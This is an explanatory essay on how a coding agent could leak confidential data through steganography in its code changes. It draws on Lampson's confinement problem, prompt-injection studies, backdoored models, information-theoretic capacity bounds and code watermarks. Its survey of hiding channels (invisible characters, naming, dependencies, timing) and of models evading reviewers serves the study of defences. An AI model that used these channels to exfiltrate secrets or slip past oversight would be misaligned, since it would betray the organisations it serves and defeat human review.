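# Hidden Leaks of Secrets Through Model-Written Code, and Whether They Can Be Confined

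## The confinement problem and the coding model

Language models now write code inside companies' private repositories, which store a software project's files and their history. A program built around the model reads the files, edits some of them, runs the tests and returns a change, which other people read, merge and often publish. By then the model has read things those people have not, such as passwords in configuration files, customer records in test data and notes about unfixed faults. The model's code could leak some of this information in a form no reader notices. Preventing this is a case of what computer security has long called the confinement problem, the task of ensuring that a program given confidential data can pass it only to its caller.

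*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop, with access to tools, that aims to complete a goal. On each turn, the model receives the task and the record of everything so far. It outputs either a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command, or a statement that the task is done. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the record. Anything the agent has read can therefore influence what it writes next.

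These agents are common. Robbes and colleagues estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted one by February 2026. In its 1 December sample, Amplifying (2026), which tracks agent use, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can inspect before they join the main code. Developers can switch off many of the agents' marks, so the true share may be higher.

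### A bug in a payment service

An engineer at a payment company that keeps its code private might assign an agent a bug that makes refunds in one currency a cent short. To find the fault, the agent reads the refund module, the configuration, a week of logs and some test records copied from real customers. It then changes forty lines in three files, adds a test, writes a commit message (the note recorded with a change) and opens a pull request. The company copies its pull requests to a public site for the shops that connect to its service, so outsiders can read the forty lines but not the files the agent read before writing them.

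Although the case is invented, its parts are ordinary. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a product that researches a repository, fixes bugs, writes its own commit messages and opens exactly one pull request per task. Administrators can tell Copilot to ignore certain files, but the cloud agent can still read and change them.

In the payment case, a secret is any data that readers of the pull request should not learn, such as the database password or the fact that a particular customer asked for a refund in March. The sender hides the secret, the receiver recovers it, and the reviewer inspects the code in between. The reviewer can be an engineer, a scanning program or another model. Here the agent would be the sender, and the receiver could be anybody who can open the public site.

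If the agent pasted the password into a comment, a reviewer could find it by searching for the password. Steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking output so that nobody notices it, is harder to catch. The refund fix works, passes its tests and looks like ordinary code, but the receiver still learns something from it.

### Why an agent might leak

Somebody may have tampered with the model during training so that it hides data whenever it meets the right material. A close parallel in older security writing is the Trojan horse, a program that does something for its author besides its advertised job. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes attacks that may need two Trojan horses, one to feed confidential data into a channel and another to rebuild it for a malicious user who lacks the clearance to read it. *20 Years of Covert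 Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen's half-joking retrospective from 1999, points out that the first program has a lot to do, since it must locate the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly without setting off alarms. A coding agent already locates the data as part of its job. If the model has been tampered with, the company can trust neither the model nor a second copy of it acting as reviewer, and it has to assume that sender and receiver settled their method long before the refund bug came up.

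Even if the model itself is sound, an outsider can plant instructions in material that the agent will read, because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes to agents. They confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in 3.3 million items searched. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. No model carried out any once the hidden comments were removed.

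That is a low rate, but the census covers only hidden text on public pages, so it would miss an instruction in plain view or in a private bug report. Most of the 43 were aimed where one would expect, since anyone with an account can write an issue, and the maintainers' own agents then read it, often with access the writer lacks. In the payment case, the obvious place to plant an instruction is the complaint about refunds. The company may trust the model's intentions but not the text it reads. The company does have an advantage over the attacker, because the planted text is somewhere in the record and a reviewer who reads everything the agent read might find it.

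The remaining possibility is a model that acts on its own aims, which neither its developer nor any outsider intended. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) treats the confined program as a strategic agent that can reason about what to send and how the receiver will interpret it. It argues that the problem comes with capability and is not mainly a matter of misaligned models. In this case, nobody has sabotaged anything, there is no planted text to find, and the receiver might be another copy of the model reading the public site. The supplier's good faith offers little reassurance, because an honest supplier can still be mistaken.

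GitHub says it limits its agent's internet access because "unexpected behavior" or "malicious instructions" could cause a leak. Unexpected behavior could include a simple mistake, such as copying a real customer's record into the new test. Ordinary scanning has a fair chance of catching such a mistake because nothing is hidden. Deliberate leaks are harder to stop, and a control that works against one cause can be useless against another. For example, filtering the bug report does nothing about a model that somebody tampered with a year ago.

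### Lampson's note

In the founding paper, *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) seeks constraints that would hold for an arbitrary program, whatever its motive. He imagines a customer who calls a service, a program owned by someone else, and has to give it data to work on. Lampson assumes that the computer already blocks unauthorised access, which leaves two ways for the service to harm the customer. It may do the job badly, in which case she can point to the wrong answers when she complains. Or it may leak her data to its owner, generally without her noticing.

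In the payment case, the company is the customer and the agent is the service. The owner is whoever would receive the secret, which could be the firm that sells the agent, the person who tampered with the model, or the author of the bug report.

Lampson lists possible leaks, from crude to subtle. The service can keep the data until the service's owner calls it. It can write to a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can signal by setting and releasing the locks that stop two programs from opening one file at once. It can also vary its load on the machine, which another program can detect as changes in the machine's speed. This last signal is noisy, but Lampson observes that a suitable encoding gets information through reliably however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

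These leaks fall into three kinds. Storage channels are places maintained by the operating system that the service can write to and an unconfined program can read. Covert channels, in Lampson's sense, are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Legitimate channels are the outputs a service is there to produce, such as the bill in Lampson's example. The service's owner must get a copy of the bill to collect the money, so the service can hide the customer's data in what it charges. Lampson reckoned that restricting the form of bills would shrink the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes stronger measures.

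### Lampson's rules and the refund bug

The strongest measures begin with the rule that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The cloud agent described in GitHub's *Application card* partly meets this requirement, because it works in a temporary environment that the system destroys after each session. But GitHub also offers Copilot Memory, a feature in public preview that stores facts about a repository for later sessions. The facts stay with that repository, its owners can delete them, and any that go unused for 28 days disappear. A user's stored preferences, however, follow that user from one repository to the next. The payment company could turn the feature off, though it would then have to explain its conventions again each time. It could not wipe the repository, which also carries information between sessions. Robbes and colleagues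 describe guidance files that agents read at the start of a task and sometimes update, and each session can also read the code that the previous one left behind.

Total isolation is a simpler rule, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this was sufficient for confinement but quite impractical, because it must also forbid requests to the operating system, where even innocent-looking ones can leak information. The rule is unworkable for a coding agent, which uses tools by definition and cannot fix the refund bug if it cannot open a file or run a test.

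In practice, companies restrict network access. GitHub's firewall is on by default and lets its agent reach a list of approved hosts, mainly package registries, along with the hosts Copilot needs to work with GitHub. When the firewall blocks a request, a warning appears on the pull request with the blocked address and the command responsible. Lampson expected that a program's attempt to escape might well reveal that it was misbehaving.

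Lampson's workable version of isolation is a rule called transitivity, which says that if a confined program calls another program the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. The customer trusts a program if she believes it will neither leak her data nor help a confined program leak it. She has to trust the operating system's supervisor because nobody can confine it. For the payment company, GitHub's own infrastructure plays the same role.

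GitHub's firewall covers less than transitivity requires. It applies to processes that the agent starts through its command line, but not to processes that start in the setup steps or to MCP servers, which are separate programs that supply the agent with extra tools and data. GitHub acknowledges these gaps and adds that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall altogether. To satisfy Lampson, the company would have to confine every such server or decide to trust it. That work is tedious but finite, and nothing about language models makes it impossible.

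Access limits help by reducing the number of secrets the agent can reach. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, the agent can reach only the repository it is working in, and it receives only the stored credentials that somebody has added to its environment. Lampson's cautious customer likewise grants a service access only to the items it needs. These limits don't protect the customer records in the test data, which the agent has already read.

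### Why generated code resembles the bill

Lampson's masking rule says that the caller must be able to determine everything the confined program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. Applied to the bill, this means the customer decides what she owes. Industry already buys things this way, Lampson points out, so the rule is less absurd than it sounds. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum and sends a purchase order, and the vendor can refuse the job if the sum is wrong. The service can't hide data in the bill because it never writes it.

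The pull request is like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. It is a permitted output, and it has to reach other people, because a fix that nobody else may read is no use to the shops that connect to the service. A firewall rule can't block it, since the agent's job is to deliver it. The company, which is in the position of Lampson's customer, can't write the pull request itself, because if its engineers could specify the forty lines in advance, they would not need the agent. A bill can be worked out from a price list, but the closest equivalent for a bug fix is a set of tests, and more than one program can pass the same tests. Giving the job to a second model that the company trusts would work only if that model could do it, in which case the company would have no reason to use the first.

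Schroeder de Witt reaches the same point from Lampson's own example. Suppose the billing routine is part of a proprietary program too complicated for the customer to certify or run herself, and she can judge only whether a bill looks roughly plausible. She then loses masking, and her only remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak. That limit is the channel's estimated capacity (the largest number of bits it can reliably carry per use) multiplied by the number of messages that pass through it. For the payment company, with *C* bits per pull request and *n* pull requests, the total leak is at most *n* × *C*.

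An engineer reviewing the refund fix is in much the same position as that customer. She can see that the change is plausible and restores the missing cent, but she can't tell whether an honest agent would have written these forty lines or forty slightly different ones. A pull request is harder to confine than a bill in one respect, because a bill is a short document whose form the system can restrict, while a pull request contains dozens of lines of code, a test and a message in free prose. But the engineer can rewrite code without changing what it does, and nobody can do that to the amount on a bill. Masking also still works in part. The company can dictate the branch name, the layout of the code and the form of the commit message, and the agent can't use anything the company dictates to carry a secret.

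Lampson's last rule, enforcement, concerns covert channels. The supervisor must make sure that the program's side effects match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious activity. The payment company has an easy version of this task because outsiders do not share a machine with the agent. They might see when a pull request appeared, but the company can hide even that by publishing once a day at a fixed hour. The agent's activity also affects the company's GitHub bill, which includes charges for computing minutes and for the text that the model processes, but readers of the public site do not receive that bill.

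Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so for a customer who will accept some leakage, Lampson suggests the less demanding option of bounding the capacity of the covert channels. Restricting the form of the bill limits a legitimate channel in the same way. But bounding a channel gives up full confinement. With an illustrative bound of ten bits per pull request, a 512-bit encryption key could still leak in 52 pull requests.

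Requiring zero leakage also limits a machine's usefulness. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) bases its definition of a "contained machine" on Lampson's problem. Such a machine must compute without leaking classified information, and none of its outputs, for any input it handles, may encode any of it. An agent that leaks one bit of classified information through one pull request fails that test. The paper also repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's point that complete imprisonment makes all information about the real world classified, so a completely contained machine cannot help with any real-world problem.

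### Cheap channels, expensive channels and a change of name

Two years after Lampson, Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation examined how closing each kind of channel would affect performance. *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* describes a "borrowed program" that might steal for its author the information it processes for the borrower. For storage channels, Lipner relied on a formal security policy that governs where such a program may write. For timing channels, Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that it could not detect the activity of others. The weakness of this proposal is that users can sense time independently of the system. Purdue University's lecture slides *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* summarise Lipner as concluding that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with minimal loss of efficiency,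 but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably and may be impossible where programs share hardware.

For the coding agent, the order of difficulty is nearly reversed. The covert channels that worried Lipner come from shared hardware, and readers of a public pull request share no hardware with the agent. Leaks through the legitimate channel looked easy to prevent in 1975, presumably because the expected output was something like a bill, which a customer could work out for herself. They become hard to prevent when the output is a program she cannot write.

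The term "covert channel" has also changed meaning, which causes confusion. Lampson introduced it for side effects such as system load, and excluded storage and legitimate channels such as the bill. By 1999, Millen reports, the field used it for both storage and timing channels, and had moved Lampson's legitimate channels under a separate heading, "information hiding". In Millen's account, two processes that use a covert channel have no permission to communicate at all. In information hiding, the parties may communicate, but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide forbidden information in permitted content. The refund fix is an example of information hiding. Proctor and Neumann had used an even narrower definition, in which covert channels exist only in systems that sort data and users by clearance level.

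Official usage today is looser. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *covert channel* as any unintended or unauthorised channel within a system that lets two cooperating parties break the security policy without exceeding their access rights. Apart from the words "within a system", this describes the payment case rather well, because the agent is allowed to write the pull request and the outsider is allowed to read it, yet doing so breaks the policy. Schroeder de Witt goes further and treats data hidden in the bill as a covert channel, though Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel.

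The label matters because the remedies differ. An engineer who takes "covert channel" in Lampson's sense will look for shared hardware and clocks, and will find little to correct. The refund fix would leak through the code itself, so the engineer needs to bound that channel's capacity, which depends on how many different versions of those forty lines the agent could have written without anyone objecting.

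## Which parts of a code change leave the model a choice

An agent can hide information only in choices that the task leaves open. If the refund bug had only one possible fix, anyone who knew the task could predict the forty lines, and reading them would reveal nothing more. If two fixes were equally acceptable, the agent could use its choice between them to reveal one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question such as whether a certain customer asked for a refund in March. A choice among *k* acceptable options conveys at most log2(*k*) bits, which is two bits for four options and three for eight. Independent choices multiply the number of possible versions, so their bits add up. Ten independent two-way choices give 1,024 versions and convey at most ten bits.

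The agent can choose between any versions of the code that both the compiler and the reviewer would accept. The compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and the reviewer rejects code that looks wrong. The differences between acceptable versions can be visible. For example, an engineer can see that a variable is called "total" rather than "amount", but she has no reason to object.

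To carry a secret, the choice must also reach the receiver unchanged. Each control in the last column of the table below therefore works by overwriting choices or by leaving fewer acceptable options.

| Layer of the change | What the agent can choose | Who would notice a difference | What removes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters a reader cannot see | Invisible or lookalike characters, mostly in comments and quoted text | Some compilers; a reviewer only if the editor marks them | Stripping or rejecting them automatically |
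| Layout | Spacing, line breaks, blank lines | Usually neither | An automatic formatter |
| Comments, documentation, commit messages | Wording, length, what to mention | The reviewer sees the text but rarely objects | Templates, deletion, rewriting by a trusted party |
| Names and interchangeable syntax | What to call things; which of several equivalent expressions to use | The reviewer sees the choice but rarely objects | Naming rules and one fixed form per construct |
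| Algorithm and behaviour | How to solve the problem; what to do in cases nobody specified | A reviewer, sometimes; the compiler accepts any valid version | Tighter specifications, more tests, independent rewriting |
| Dependencies and versions | Which outside package to use, and which release of it | The installer, if the package does not exist; a reviewer, if it looks odd | An approved list and pinned versions |
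| Number, size, order and timing | How to divide the work and when to deliver it | Usually neither | One combined change, a size limit, a fixed schedule |

Published measurements cover only part of this table. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) tested hidden data in the messages that agents send, including invisible characters, spacing, word choice, timing and size, but not in code changes. Research on code watermarks covers names and syntax. None of the studies discussed here measured hidden leakage through commit messages, the choice of algorithm, dependencies, or the order and timing of code changes. For those layers, we can describe the model's freedom to choose and sometimes bound it, but no experiment has shown how much of it a sender could use.

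### Characters a reader cannot see

Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number, includes some characters that display nothing. Some of these control the direction of text, which Hebrew and Arabic need because they run from right to left. Unicode also includes visible characters that look the same as a letter from another alphabet. Most programming languages accept both kinds inside comments and quoted text, because programs have to handle the world's languages.

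*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that invisible characters could make code look harmless to a reviewer while the compiler read it differently. The paper was about hidden faults, but characters that no reviewer sees could also carry data out of a repository. Before publishing, Boucher and Anderson warned nineteen software suppliers and gave them 99 days to prepare. Nine committed to releasing a patch.

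Since then, editors and code hosts have begun to flag deceptive characters. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner on files that contain direction-changing characters, and Bitbucket and GitLab began to make those characters visible. The editor Visual Studio Code now highlights both directional characters and possible lookalikes by default. Among compilers, Rust's gives an error and GCC gives a warning, while the Java team decided that editors should handle the problem. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a broader warning for hidden Unicode text, noting that AI in particular may read such text differently from how it appears.

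Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* describes a campaign in March 2026 that hid malicious code in characters most editors show as blank space. The security firm Aikido found at least 151 compromised repositories, where the visible parts of the changes were small edits in each project's usual style. The hidden text carried code into repositories rather than secrets out of them, but the campaign shows how much invisible text can still get past a reader. Aikido recommended automated scanning because visual review does not catch the hidden characters.

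Banning directional characters outright would cause the payment company very little trouble if its code and comments are all in English, but it would cause more in a project that uses Hebrew. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) argues against simply forbidding these characters and recommends tools that automatically remove the spurious ones and insert the correct ones. This should prevent leaks through directional characters about as well as a ban, because the tool, rather than the model, determines where they go.

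Boucher and Anderson propose a looser rule, which allows directional characters in comments and quoted text as long as each one is properly closed. This stops the display trick, but the agent can still choose whether to include characters nobody can see, so a company worried about leaks needs a stricter rule.

### Layout and prose

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) ranks changes to code by how deep they go. The shallowest affect only spacing, comments, blank lines and the order of imports (the lines that bring in outside code). According to the paper, these changes leave the program's syntax tree, the compiler's outline of its structure, unchanged. The agent can therefore vary layout almost freely, though less so in Python, where indentation has meaning. Layout is also the easiest layer to standardize. Many teams already run a formatter, a program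 that lays out all code by the same rules and discards the agent's choice of spacing.

A formatter does not change the wording of comments, and wording offers far more choice than spacing. A comment explaining why the refund code rounds at the end could be worded in hundreds of ways. The reviewer will check that the comment is true and perhaps that it is useful, but will not check the agent's choice of adjectives. The compiler discards comments and never receives the commit message.

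Metere's controls for text become more drastic as the hiding place gets closer to the text's meaning. Removing invisible characters makes no difference to the reader. A later stage replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one standard form, and the most drastic has another model rephrase the whole message. A cruder option is for the payment company to delete the comments from the public copy and build each commit message from a ticket number and a fixed phrase, but the shops that connect to its service would then have to work out the fix for themselves.

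### Names and interchangeable syntax

Programming languages offer several ways to write the same thing, and most names inside a program don't affect how it runs. Choi and colleagues used this freedom to put a 24-bit mark in Python files, enough to distinguish about 17 million model identifiers, without changing what the programs do. The mark is meant to identify the model that wrote the code, but it also shows that information can be stored in choices a reviewer would normally overlook.

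A project's conventions remove some of this freedom. If every name in the refund module is in lower case with underscores, a name written differently will stand out, and a checking program can reject it. The convention fixes the style of a name but not its words, so "refund_total" and "total_refund" both pass. Names that outside programs call are more constrained, because changing them would break the shops' software. A company could have a tool rename everything else in the public copy, but this would make the code unpleasant to read.

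### Algorithm and behaviour

The agent could fix the missing cent by storing amounts as whole cents, or by keeping fractions and rounding once at the end. These are different programs, but both will compile, and both may pass the tests if those check only the final amount. A reviewer is more likely to have an opinion about this choice than about a variable name, particularly if one version is slower or harder to maintain, but competent engineers often disagree about such choices.

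The model also has a choice wherever nobody specified the behaviour, such as the wording of an error message or the response to a refund of zero. The company can narrow this freedom by specifying more behaviour and adding tests, but that becomes a lot of work well before the freedom is gone. If a trusted second model rewrote the fix, it would replace the original choices, provided that it worked from the task and not from the first model's code. Otherwise it might copy the algorithm, along with any information conveyed by the choice of algorithm.

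### Dependencies and their versions

A dependency is an outside package that a program relies on. The repository's manifest file lists the package's name and often its version, and an installer fetches the package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If *k* packages would do the job, the choice among them conveys at most log2(*k*) bits. Npm holds about 4.2 million names, so a completely free choice could convey about 22 bits. If only four packages are acceptable, the limit is two bits. If each of those four has eight permitted versions, there are 32 combinations and the limit rises to five bits. Pinning each package to one version brings it back to two.

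It is hard to say how many options are acceptable in practice. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that dependency choices rarely have one correct answer and that tests do not reveal whether a choice was good. They examined 117,062 dependency changes in public pull requests by agents and people. Agents chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability in 2.46% of the cases where they added or updated a dependency, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version already existed for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable picks. Evidently nothing in those projects forced the agents to choose a particular version, even when there was a good reason to prefer one.

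The options are also varied. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found 3,988 different external libraries imported across 26,760 agent-written pull requests. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, and a quarter of the new dependencies had no version specified. Singla and colleagues used the same collection of pull requests, but their percentages imply that agents added about 24,000 dependencies, while Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Twist and Zhang covered fewer languages and ignored lock files, which record exact versions and include packages that other packages need. That may explain some of the gap, but it is too wide to treat either figure as settled.

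Models also name packages that do not exist, which suggests that very little constrains their choice of name as they write. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions. Churilov counted a name as invented only if it was absent from the registry when the model produced it, and confirmed absences with two separate checks on each of two days. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, but any two models shared on average only about 22% of their combined invented names.

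An earlier experiment by Spracklen and colleagues, which Churilov repeated, found average package hallucination rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The best open models have since caught up, but small ones have not. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 63.1% for one small model writing Rust. Misleading requests make hallucination more likely. When a user asked for help with a non-existent npm package by name, 16 of the 17 models tested in *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) treated the package as real.

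These numbers measure errors, not hidden messages. They probably overstate the problem for coding agents, which can look up a package and which Churilov did not test. An invented package name would also be a clumsy way to leak anything, because installation normally fails. A separate danger is that an attacker could register the name and wait for someone to install the package. About 1% of the invented names were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

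Checking that a package exists is therefore worthwhile, and *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes enforcing this while the model writes. But it does little for confinement, because the model can still choose among millions of real names. An approved list narrows the choice far more. The refund fix needs no new package, so the company can forbid new dependencies altogether, which reduces this layer to zero bits and avoids a download that outsiders might see.

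### The number, size, order and timing of changes

An agent decides how to divide its work, which file to edit first and when to finish. The compiler receives only the resulting files. How closely people follow the steps in between depends on how the agent is used. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy. At the lower levels, a person approves each suggestion or set of edits. From the fifth level up, nobody approves individual steps. At the fifth level, the reviewer judges the finished pull request and may never look at the steps that produced it.

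Most of this freedom is easy to remove. The company can hide the number and order of the agent's commits by combining them into one before publishing, and it can remove the agent's control over timing by publishing at a fixed hour. Random delays would be weaker, since Metere notes that they reduce how much message timing can convey but that only a constant schedule closes the channel completely.

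The size of a change is harder to control. A limit of sixty lines still lets the agent choose between writing forty and forty-one, and padding every fix to the same length would leave the company maintaining code that does nothing. The agent can also withhold the fix. Metere notes that a choice between sending and not sending can always leak one bit, and an outsider waiting for the refund fix will notice if it never appears.

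## How many bits generated code can carry

The number of acceptable versions of a code change limits how much information the choice among them can convey. How much reaches the receiver also depends on how likely the model is to write each version and whether the receiver reads the choice correctly. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, includes measures of both effects.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

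Suppose there are two acceptable ways to fix the refund bug, A and B. If the model writes each of them half the time, someone about to open the file faces one bit of uncertainty. If the model writes A nine times out of ten, that person can guess fairly well, and the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits. This average uncertainty is the entropy of the output *Y*. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possible output *y* by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results and change the sign:

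*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log2 *p*(*y*)

Mutual information measures how much the output tells a reader about the secret *X*. It is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand, minus the uncertainty that remains once the reader has seen the code:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

Suppose the secret is whether a certain customer asked for a refund in March. If the receiver thinks yes and no are equally likely, *H*(*X*) is one bit. If the agent's choice between A and B depends only on the answer, and the code arrives unchanged, the receiver has no uncertainty left and the mutual information is one bit. Now suppose an engineer tidies the code before publication and happens to turn A into B, or B into A, one time in ten. The receiver can then be only 90% sure of the answer, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the tidying swapped the two versions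 half the time, the mutual information would be zero.

The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information a sender can reach by adjusting how often it uses each option. The tidied code has a capacity of 0.53 bits per change. Shannon proved that a sender who spreads a message over enough uses can make errors as rare as it likes at any rate below capacity, but not at any rate above it. Sending a 128-bit encryption key would therefore take about 241 changes.

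### What the reviewer accepts and what the model normally writes

If a reviewer will accept any of *N* programs, one submission carries at most log2(*N*) bits. This limit depends on the task, the tests and how much variation the reviewer tolerates, not on the model. The payment company can therefore lower it by being stricter about what it accepts.

The limit is lower if the sender must also match the model's normal distribution, so that each version of the code appears as often as it would from an honest model. The information the code carries, *I*(*X*;*Y*), can never exceed the code's entropy, *H*(*Y*). Matching the distribution keeps *H*(*Y*) at its normal value, so the rate cannot exceed the entropy of what the model ordinarily writes.

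The two limits can be far apart. Suppose a bug has four acceptable fixes, so the choice among them can carry two bits if the reviewer is indifferent. If an honest model writes one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. A sender that used all four equally often would convey about eight times as much, but three quarters of its fixes would be ones an honest model rarely writes. Anyone counting the versions would notice within a few pull requests.

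Keeping count is hard because the same bug seldom comes up twice and forty-line fixes are rarely identical. The company would have to know how likely an honest model was to write each version, which means running such a model on the same task. Unless someone makes that comparison, the sender only has to satisfy the reviewer, and the higher limit applies.

Cryptographers have studied the stricter case because they want to mark a model's output without changing it noticeably. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) studies marked output that no efficient test can tell from ordinary output. Such marks depend on the model's uncertainty, or entropy, about each token (the word fragment or symbol it writes at each step), so a token that the model was certain to write can't carry any of the mark. Making the mark survive editing takes more entropy. Earlier schemes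 that could withstand heavy editing needed a fixed share of the tokens to have entropy that grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. The paper reduces the requirement to one bit of entropy in each of those tokens, though its main result covers only random substitutions.

### Code against prose

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. In code, that probability is concentrated on fewer tokens than in prose, so code has less entropy per token. Dozens of words could plausibly follow "The minister" in a news story, while "for i in range" in a Python program is almost certain to continue with an opening bracket. The programming language's rules determine many tokens, and once the agent has named a variable, it has to use the same name whenever it refers to that variable.

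In *WaterMod*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) had a small model continue news articles, solve school mathematics problems and write short Python programs. Its average token entropy was lower for the mathematics and the code than for the news.

There is less evidence on the size of the effect. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write low-level code for graphics processors. For one operation, the average entropy ranged from about 0.05 to 0.24 per token, which is less than half a bit whether the figures are in bits or in nats, the other common unit. They used a setting that keeps a model close to its most likely choices, so code from an agent with looser settings might be able to carry more bits. As a rough illustration, if the refund fix were 400 tokens long and averaged 0.1 bits per token, it would have 40 bits of entropy in total.

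Redko and colleagues also compared the same computations written in CUDA, a widely used language for graphics processors, and in a much rarer internal format from a compiler called TVM. Entropy was higher for the rarer format with every model and operation they tested. The models also had more trouble with that format, and when they revised their programs over several rounds, fewer of them worked each time. Some of the extra entropy presumably came from the models' uncertainty about how to write the program at all, so the rarer format may offer less extra room to hide data than the higher entropy implies. If the reviewer runs the code, a sender can't use versions that fail to compile.

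Code's capacity to carry hidden bits is concentrated in a minority of tokens. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, found that variable names made up a large share of the high-entropy tokens. They tested two watermarks on code from StarCoder, an open model of the time that solved only 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. An ordinary watermark nudged the model's choice at every token. When they made it strong enough to detect reliably, the share of problems solved fell to 25.3%. A second watermark left the low-entropy tokens alone, and the share fell only to 32.6%. On a harder set of data-science problems, even the selective watermark cut the share from 26.3% to 18.8%, though the ordinary one cut it to 8.6%.

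Lee and colleagues also tested a watermark designed to leave the model's distribution unchanged, so it fairly illustrates the lower limit. At normal settings, the detector performed at about chance on three sets of Python problems. When they raised the randomness of the model's choices, the detector improved, ranking a watermarked program above a human-written one about 74% of the time. But even without a watermark, the added randomness cut StarCoder's success rate on HumanEval from 33.4% to 18.3%. A tampered model could make room for more hidden bits in the same way, but a reviewer would start to question why its code failed more often.

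All of these experiments used short, self-contained programs. The human-written solutions in Lee and colleagues' three main test sets averaged 57 tokens. Code can carry fewer hidden bits per token than prose, but a coding agent may write thousands of tokens in a day, which can make up the difference. A pull request also includes comments and a commit message, which are prose.

### Entropy over a whole program

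Token-level figures can also understate how much choice a model has over a complete program. The entropy of a whole sequence is the sum of the entropies at each step, where each step's entropy is an average over everything the model might have written up to that point:

*H*(*Y*) = Σ *H*(*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> | *Y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *Y*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

A program has too many possible beginnings to average over them all, so researchers usually let the model write one program and add up the entropy at each step. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) argue in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that this shortcut tends to underestimate the true entropy.

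In an invented version of the refund fix, the model corrects the rounding line nine times out of ten, and the rest of the change follows automatically. One time in ten, it restructures the module in one of 1,024 equally likely ways. The first decision has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The restructuring has ten bits but happens only a tenth of the time, so the total is 0.47 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.47 bits. Someone who measures entropy along a single run will usually see the short fix and report 0.47 bits, less than a third of the true value. Occasionally they will see the restructuring and report 10.47 bits.

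The average over many random runs is correct, both in this example and in general, so the shortcut is unreliable but not wrong in principle. It is systematically wrong when the model always picks its most likely token, as in Park and colleagues' measurements, because the restructured module then never appears. Their ranking of news above code probably holds, but a total calculated this way could be much too low.

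Le and colleagues built a watermark that selects among complete outputs instead of nudging individual tokens, and tested it on short Python problems with a seven-billion-parameter model. It scored 80.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many marked programs the detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Lee and colleagues' selective token-level mark scored 70.2, and the two did almost equally little harm to the code. But an older watermark that also works on complete outputs scored only 69.2, so the design of the scheme matters at least as much as the level at which it operates. These marks only record that a model wrote the program, so the scores show that choices between whole programs are usable but don't measure how many bits those choices could carry.

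### What code watermarks have carried

The best public measurements of actual messages in code come from a different kind of watermark, which carries an identifier such as the model's name. The watermark's payload is the number of bits in that identifier. To build such a watermark, researchers have to answer the same questions as a defender: which coding choices can vary without breaking the program, how many there are, and whether a message encoded in them can be recovered.

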